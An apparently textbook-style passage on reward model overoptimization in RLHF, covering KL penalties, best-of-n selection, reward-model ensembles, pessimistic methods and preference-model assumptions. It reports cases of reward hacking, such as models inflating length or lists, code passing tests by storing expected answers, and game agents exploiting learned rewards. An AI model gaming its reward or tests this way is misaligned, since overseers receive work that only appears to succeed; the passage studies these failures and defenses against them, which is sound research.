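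In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model from the imitation stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model. If the new model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give each response it produces, the divergence is 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten.

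Reinforcement learning uses the fitted reward model's scores as if they were the true reward. Many reward models would fit the annotators' choices almost equally well, but the pipeline keeps only one. A score of 3 therefore has the same effect on training whether thousands of similar comparisons support it or none do.

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem would justify using one reward model if its scores were posterior means and the system had nothing more to learn. The KL penalty wouldn't change that, because it doesn't depend on the reward. But the best-fitting reward model's scores can be far from the posterior means where comparisons are scarce.

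### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen models get worse when training pushed a learned score too far, but measuring the effect takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

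The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the original model of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

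If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to these formulas, where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods:

- For best-of-n, the gain is d(a − bd).
- For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(a − b log d).

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

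With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

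Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected.

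The experiment leaves out another source of error, mistaken labels. Human annotators sometimes choose a response that only looks right, but the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

### What later work has changed

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality when they studied such methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. These methods still rely on a single estimate of what people prefer, but the estimate is implicit in the language model's probabilities.

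Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds bd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each round.

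Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest reward models, growth with the logarithm itself fits about equally well, but that is also slow.

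In their theory, the gain can grow only with the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Developers should therefore let the model move further from the reference model as they collect more comparisons, but only logarithmically. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, without reinforcement learning or human annotators.

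The proof that this gain is achievable uses posterior means as scores, which is Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse. With such scores, further optimization can't reduce the average true reward. The decline in the experiments therefore occurs because the networks' scores are not posterior means.

### When more data doesn't help

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that trusting the best-fitting reward can keep causing a loss no matter how many comparisons the learner sees. Its example has four actions, here called A to D, and two features. The first feature adds x to an action's reward and the second adds y. The learner doesn't know the true values, which are x = −1 and y = 0.1.

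Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The last column of the table shows the fitted rewards for large n if B wins its comparison with C.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| B | First only | −1 | n | 1.36 |
| C | Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Second only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so comparing them reveals y. The only evidence about x is the comparison between B and C. C is better, but annotators choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so B wins 27 per cent of the time. When B wins, the best fit makes x as large as the learner's limits allow, and the policy chooses A, which is worth 1 less than D. The average shortfall is about 0.27 when n is large, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 0.1 for every n above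 1.

A pessimistic policy keeps every pair of values for x and y that fits the data reasonably well, and scores each action by the lowest reward that any of those pairs gives it. The range for x stays wide because it depends on one comparison, so A and B get low scores. The range for y narrows as n grows, so D's score approaches 0.1 even though nobody has compared D with anything. With high probability, the policy's shortfall is at most a constant divided by the square root of n.

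More data doesn't help the best-fitting policy here because all the new comparisons are between A and B. If even 1 per cent were between B and C, the fit would eventually estimate x correctly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) argue in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a similar gap arises with language models, because there are so many possible responses that the comparisons may not cover the best ones. They also choose which comparisons to collect, and prove that their pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks at about the same rate.

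Averaging over the posterior wouldn't necessarily help either. If the learner's prior for x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior mean after B's lucky win is about 0.41, so a policy that averages also chooses A. That choice is best on average over the values the prior allows, but bad when x is −1.

The exact pessimistic method requires a reward that is linear in known features, so developers can't apply it directly to a whole neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers can instead penalize departures from the original model, as RLHF already does.

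### What the KL penalty protects against

The KL penalty protects well against moderate errors on very rare responses. Under the penalty, the ideal new model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives a particular nonsensical response once in a million times. That response's score would have to be about 14 points above the others before the new model gave it half the time.

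The penalty is much less effective against errors on common responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose a reference model apologizes in 5 per cent of its responses, and the reward model scores these 3 points too high. If β is again 1 and all responses are equally good, the new model apologizes 51 per cent of the time, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.9 nats.

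The penalty also does not account for how much evidence supports a score. It depends only on the two models' probabilities, so if two kinds of response start out equally rare, making either one more common by the same amount incurs the same penalty, even if one is well tested and annotators never saw the other. One way to account for the evidence is to train several reward models and penalize their disagreement.

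In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t² for the reference model's responses, so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that gives responses with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times gets at least the same increase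 with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, without giving better responses.

If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same strategy takes about 10 nats in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit when errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

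Whether the reward model's errors are independent of response quality matters as much as the tails of the error distribution. In one example, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its scores for mediocre responses have large random errors that average zero. Almost all the highest scores then go to mediocre responses, so selecting the highest-scoring responses brings no improvement.

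Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible responses, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Still, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on response quality. The theorem shows only that disastrous policies exist within the penalty's limits, and ordinary training may not find them.

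### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-n has no KL penalty, so only the number of responses limits how far it can exploit a mistake in the reward model. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The system then returns a worthless response about 1 per cent of the time with 10 responses, 10 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* One term in their bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The other grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the language model's ordinary responses. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as common, so it can magnify an error on a rare response that hardly affected ε. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall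 can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, then ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more common any response can become. It gives each response a weight of (score − λ)/s, or zero if the score is below λ. The setting s controls how cautious the algorithm is, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. It then draws responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If scores run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.05, no response becomes more than about 20 times as common. The worthless responses in the example would then make up about 2 per cent of the output, however many responses the system draws.

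The method needs roughly 20 sampled responses, times a logarithmic factor. Applying a KL penalty of the same strength with the same accept-or-reject procedure could take e²⁰ responses, or almost 500 million.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics questions with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the model's ordinary responses.

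| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pessimism prevented the harm from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two largest. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best value of s but didn't tune n. The ideal s depends on the reward model's error, which developers usually don't know.

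### Current training and checkable rewards

Reward hacking remains a problem in current training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a central concern in RLHF. It advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score, and to test the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer is correct. This approach is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey covers it as an extension of RLHF. Using a check removes the errors that come from fitting a score to a limited number of comparisons. A pass-or-fail reward also can't have heavy-tailed errors, because it has only two values.

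But training still treats passing the check as if it were the real goal. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs solve a problem properly, and 0.1 per cent pass the tests by a trick, such as storing the expected answers. If training rewards every pass equally, about 9 per cent of the programs it reinforces use the trick. If the model solves a harder problem properly only 0.01 per cent of the time but uses the trick just as often, the share is about 91 per cent.

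Exact rewards caused this kind of failure before developers used them to train language models. Kwa and colleagues cite an agent from 2016 that got a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. The game calculated the score correctly, so a more accurate estimate would not have helped. Huang and colleagues note a similar gap in their mathematics tests, which check only the final answer, so a response with a faulty proof can still count as correct.

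## Reward models that report their uncertainty

Training the same reward model several times shows how much its scores depend on chance. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described training ten reward models of the same design independently on a standard set of human comparisons. The models gave considerably different scores to a harmless question and answer about Superman, and Gopalan said that such differences were common across a large test set.

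The spread of scores in such an ensemble serves as a rough posterior over a response's true reward. Developers must then decide how this spread should affect training.

### Averaging adds no caution

The usual training objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence, is linear in the reward, so, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies, averaging it over the posterior replaces each response's score with its posterior mean. A response that is certainly worth 2 has the same effect on training as one that might be worth anything from −8 to 12, with a mean of 2. Any caution beyond using the mean requires a further assumption.

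### A bonus or a penalty

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start with a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over rewards. They look for the single score that should replace this distribution in the usual objective, and show that two different assumptions lead to opposite adjustments.

The first assumption comes from a Bayesian account of reinforcement learning, which treats the reference model as the prior and supposes that a response with reward r is "optimal" with probability proportional to e^(r/β). The trained policy is the posterior over responses, given that the response is optimal. If r is uncertain, averaging e^(r/β) over its possible values gives an effective score of β log E[e^(r/β)]. The highest possible rewards dominate this average because the exponential grows so fast. If r is normally distributed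 with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ + σ²/(2β).

The second assumption is that an adversary chooses the reward distribution to make the response score badly, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the chosen distribution and the posterior. The effective score is now −β log E[e^(−r/β)], which depends mostly on the lowest possible rewards. For a normal distribution, it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

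Suppose a response has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 0.1. The adjustment is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so the response scores 3.25 under the first assumption and 0.75 under the second. In the second case, the adversary lowers the mean to −0.5, and the penalty for that shift adds 1.25 back to the score.

These adjustments strongly affect the trained policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β). If the uncertain response and one that is certainly worth 2 were equally likely before training, their probabilities afterwards differ by a factor of about 270,000, in favor of the uncertain response with the bonus and against it with the penalty.

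A developer who wants the highest average reward, less the KL penalty, has no reason to use either adjustment. The bonus appears because the calculation averages the probability of being optimal, which isn't linear in the reward. The uncertainty penalty comes from the adversary, and its size depends on the coefficient that limits the adversary. Hahami and colleagues set that coefficient equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, and say that the two needn't match. If the adversary's coefficient were 1, the uncertain response would score 1.875 instead of 0.75.

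### Three ways to combine scores

Researchers were already using penalties of this kind with ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules: taking the mean of the models' scores, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the worst-case formula. If the penalty for changing the probabilities is very large, the adversary leaves them unchanged, which gives the mean. As that penalty approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the posterior is normal, the formula is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

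The table applies the rules to two responses, one that divides five reward models and one on which they agree.

| Rule | Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 | Five scores of 1 | Adversary's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | Very high |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1 | 1, with a normal posterior |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | Close to zero |

The mean selects the disputed response, and the other two rules select the agreed one. Choosing the agreed response avoids a bad one if the dissenting model is right, but gives up a response worth 3 for one worth 1 if the other four are right.

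The variance penalty can be far too large. With the trade-off coefficient at 0.1, it gives the disputed response a score of −18, although no model scored it below −2 and the exact formula gives −1.84. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. But a variance estimate from five scores is also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71 per cent.

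In some of their reinforcement learning runs, Coste and colleagues multiplied the variance by 0.1. They got their best results with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues' default multiplier would be 50 at that coefficient. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen multiplier may compensate for variances that don't match the models' real errors.

Scores from different models also need a common zero point. Human comparisons fix only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model could add its own constant to every score for that prompt. The lowest score might then come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

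### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The models in each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in random initialization and data order. They ran their main comparisons both with clean preference labels and with 25 per cent of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

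In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score, or penalising variance among its scores, prevented any decline in the gold score. Using the mean did not prevent a decline when labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the mean.

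With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. Going from four models to five made little difference in most cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found less benefit. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

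An ensemble of reward models works better when its members have different pretraining. One test used reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members didn't. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any more cautious way of combining them, or nearly as well.

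Reinforcement learning still exploited weaknesses that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. About 8 per cent of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, compared with about half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

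### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation using only the models' scores can reveal it. Suppose five models all give long answers 2 points too many. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were 2 points better and the models scored them correctly. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a new human judgement or a check of the answer.

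Partly shared errors also make an ensemble less useful than its size suggests. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore have an effective size of 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. Adding models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1.67. Afrin and Shihab also estimated that a real panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

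Disagreement can therefore be a misleading measure of risk. Suppose an ensemble has five reward models, each with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the variance between their scores averages 0.8, and the error of their mean has a variance of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance between scores falls to 0.32 while the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.68, so a variance penalty would be smaller for the less reliable ensemble.

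*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the optimal policy for the models' average reward. If the models share a bias, the policy's objective contains it too.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five reward models on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. No rule was clearly better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. The mean of all five models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, so the test could easily have missed differences between the rules.

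An outside judge also makes errors, and if Afrin and Shihab measured the models against only one, its random errors would look like a mistake shared by the whole ensemble. Two judges with independent errors would solve this, but independence is hard to establish. The two learned judges they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended ones.

### Discounting fragile updates

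*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertainty inside a single reward model. In the training method it modifies, the language model writes several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an advantage with the wrong sign changes the response's likelihood in the wrong direction.

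The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights. Ono and colleagues calculate Δ, the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign of a response's advantage. Δ is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against.

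Suppose two responses each score 0.6 above average, and ε is 0.1. The first response's features are at a distance of 2 from the group's average, so Δ is 0.3 and training uses two-thirds of its advantage. The second response's features are at a distance of 10, so Δ is 0.06. Its multiplier is about −0.67, so training makes this response less likely despite its above-average score.

Ono and colleagues compared their method with standard reinforcement learning and three other safeguards. The first is an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty. The second, BSPO, trains the reward model differently. The third, AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimates uncertainty from a single model's last layer and optimizes a pessimistic reward. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in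 which a gold model rated the trained model's response above a reference response. The first three columns are for summaries and the last is for general instructions.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Standard training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
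| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| Sign-robust training | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

Sign-robust training helped most with the smallest model and when preference data were scarce. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, it did no better than standard training and much worse than BSPO. The ensemble did worse than standard training on all three summary tests, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Its members were smaller than the other methods' reward models so that the total size would be similar, but larger members did not help on Pythia 1B.

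Ono and colleagues used the gold model's judgements, which real developers don't have, to choose every method's settings. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, both standard and sign-robust training collapsed, so sign-robust training doesn't replace the KL penalty. It also may not catch a bias that the reward model has learned firmly. If the model learned from thousands of comparisons to favour long answers, a small change in its weights might not reverse that preference.

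### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Best-of-n selection doesn't retrain the language model, so a penalty for uncertainty has to change which response the system picks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it trained on. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. It reverses an older technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states it can't predict.

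They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and "Peak" is the best result at any number of responses.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
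|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it picked the most familiar response without using the reward model's scores. When there were many responses to choose from, using those scores made its choices worse.

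The penalty measures how unfamiliar a response is, which is only a proxy for the chance that its score is wrong. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required formatting first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the usual format from 976th to first. But the penalty could also reject a correct solution that uses an unusual method. A network that reproduced the features more accurately worked less well because it also got better at reproducing unfamiliar ones.

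### Pessimistic and Bayesian reward models

Developers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model and uses it to pick the best of 64 responses. It then adjusts the model to score its picks lower relative to typical responses, while still fitting the human comparisons, and repeats the process. A response keeps a high score only if lowering that score would make the model fit the comparisons worse.

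They used each reward model to train a small language model to write summaries, with and without a KL penalty. They then used another language model to judge how often these summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred without a KL penalty, but its best result was almost the same as that of an ordinary reward model with the penalty. Using both gave a worse result than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much pessimism. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic model without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary model with one.

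A Bayesian reward model can instead use its prior to target a shared bias. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from many non-negative factors, with a prior under which most factors contribute little or nothing. This is meant to reduce the influence of superficial features such as length. On a test set where the worse response was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

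Language models trained with this reward had mixed results. One model's score for following instructions rose from 72.8 to 78.2 per cent, while another's score on a test of common sense fell from 72.5 to 60.7 per cent. Two experts compared the first model's answers to 50 prompts before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained version 51 per cent of the time and the original 31 per cent.

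### When pessimism is worth its cost

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that it is more reasonable to choose an action with a slightly lower estimated reward if it is much less uncertain. Their method trains several language models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability.

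Suppose the more uncertain of two actions has an estimated reward of 2.1 and the other has 2. If the estimates are correct posterior means and only the average reward matters, the more uncertain action is the better choice, and avoiding it loses 0.1 on average. Pessimism is worth that loss if the search tends to find overestimated responses, or if the reward understates how bad the worst outcomes are. The first problem occurs with current reward models, as the collapse in Xu and colleagues' experiment shows. The second matters more for advice about medicines than for summaries of Reddit posts, but these experiments mostly measured ordinary quality and provide little evidence about rare, serious harm.

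The variance penalty is only as accurate as the uncertainty estimate. If a reward model reports half the true standard deviation, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be, and if it reports double, the penalty is four times what it should be and rules out many good responses. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training data make calibration harder, because a preference shared by 51 per cent of people can get the same label as one shared by 99 per cent. They suggest recording how strong each preference is and training the reward model to predict it.

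None of these penalties accounts for the value of learning more. Like the agent with the unlabeled folder, a developer who is uncertain could ask, by collecting human judgements on the responses the ensemble's models disagree about. Gleave and Irving tried this in 2022, and Afrin and Shihab report that it worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, so disagreement was a poor guide to which comparisons to collect.

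## Assumptions about how people choose

The reward models in an ensemble all share an assumption about how annotators choose, so comparing them can't test it. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic (S-shaped) curve, with a setting β for how reliably people pick the better option. If the options have total rewards G_A and G_B, a person prefers A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B))).

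Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the formula to one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, adding up the predicted reward over each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under the plain formula, a person would choose a clip that is 10 points worse only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a single mistake could badly distort the fit. With the adjustment, they would choose it about once in 20. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still uses the plain formula to train a self-driving system, with annotators choosing the more ethical of two drives.

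*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recounts a proof that unlimited comparisons determine every option's total reward, up to a constant, if the formula is right and people see everything that happens. But developers normally fix the formula in advance, and more data won't correct a mistake in it. Suppose annotators judge code more carefully than essays, so that for equally large differences in quality they choose the better code 88 per cent of the time and the better essay 73 per cent of the time. With the same β, the formula requires twice the difference in reward to produce 88 per cent as to produce 73 per cent, so a learner that assumes a single β concludes that the difference in code matters twice as much.

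### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose the vegetables for her health.

They show how much harm this confusion can do in a world with three states. An agent starts in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step. From there it can go to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the waiting state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes.

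Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 and the goal gives a reward of 100. The table shows each state's reward and its value, which is how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts there instead of in the waiting state.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

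Suppose people compare single moves and take account of what each move leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method then learns the value column as if it were the reward. Under this learned reward, staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 97.1 per step and moving on 1.9, so the agent stays there forever.

A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value, the intermediate state appears to give a reward of 1.9 per step, and the agent still stays there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst result if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again. They expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. Rewarding the steps people value can therefore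 make an agent behave unlike people, since here it repeats one step and never finishes.

They see the same pattern in an experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward gave credit for getting closer to the key.

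The confusion of means and ends may not be the only cause. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits of this kind only when they froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. They also report that learned rewards were often badly timed over short clips, which agents could exploit in some games. Their results with human annotators in Pong and Breakout are clearer evidence of the confusion. The researchers had told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by letting the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart.

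Rewarding the steps that lead to a goal can also speed up learning. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents did slightly better with a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward helped by assigning reward to behaviour that usually comes before success.

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an alternative choice model that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores a clip by its total reward plus the value of the state it ends in, and developers can learn both parts from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a small remaining error could have severe effects.

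### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The formula also assumes that people know what they are comparing. Lang and colleagues study evaluators who see only part of an agent's work and fill in the rest from their beliefs. These evaluators choose according to the average reward they expect, given what they saw.

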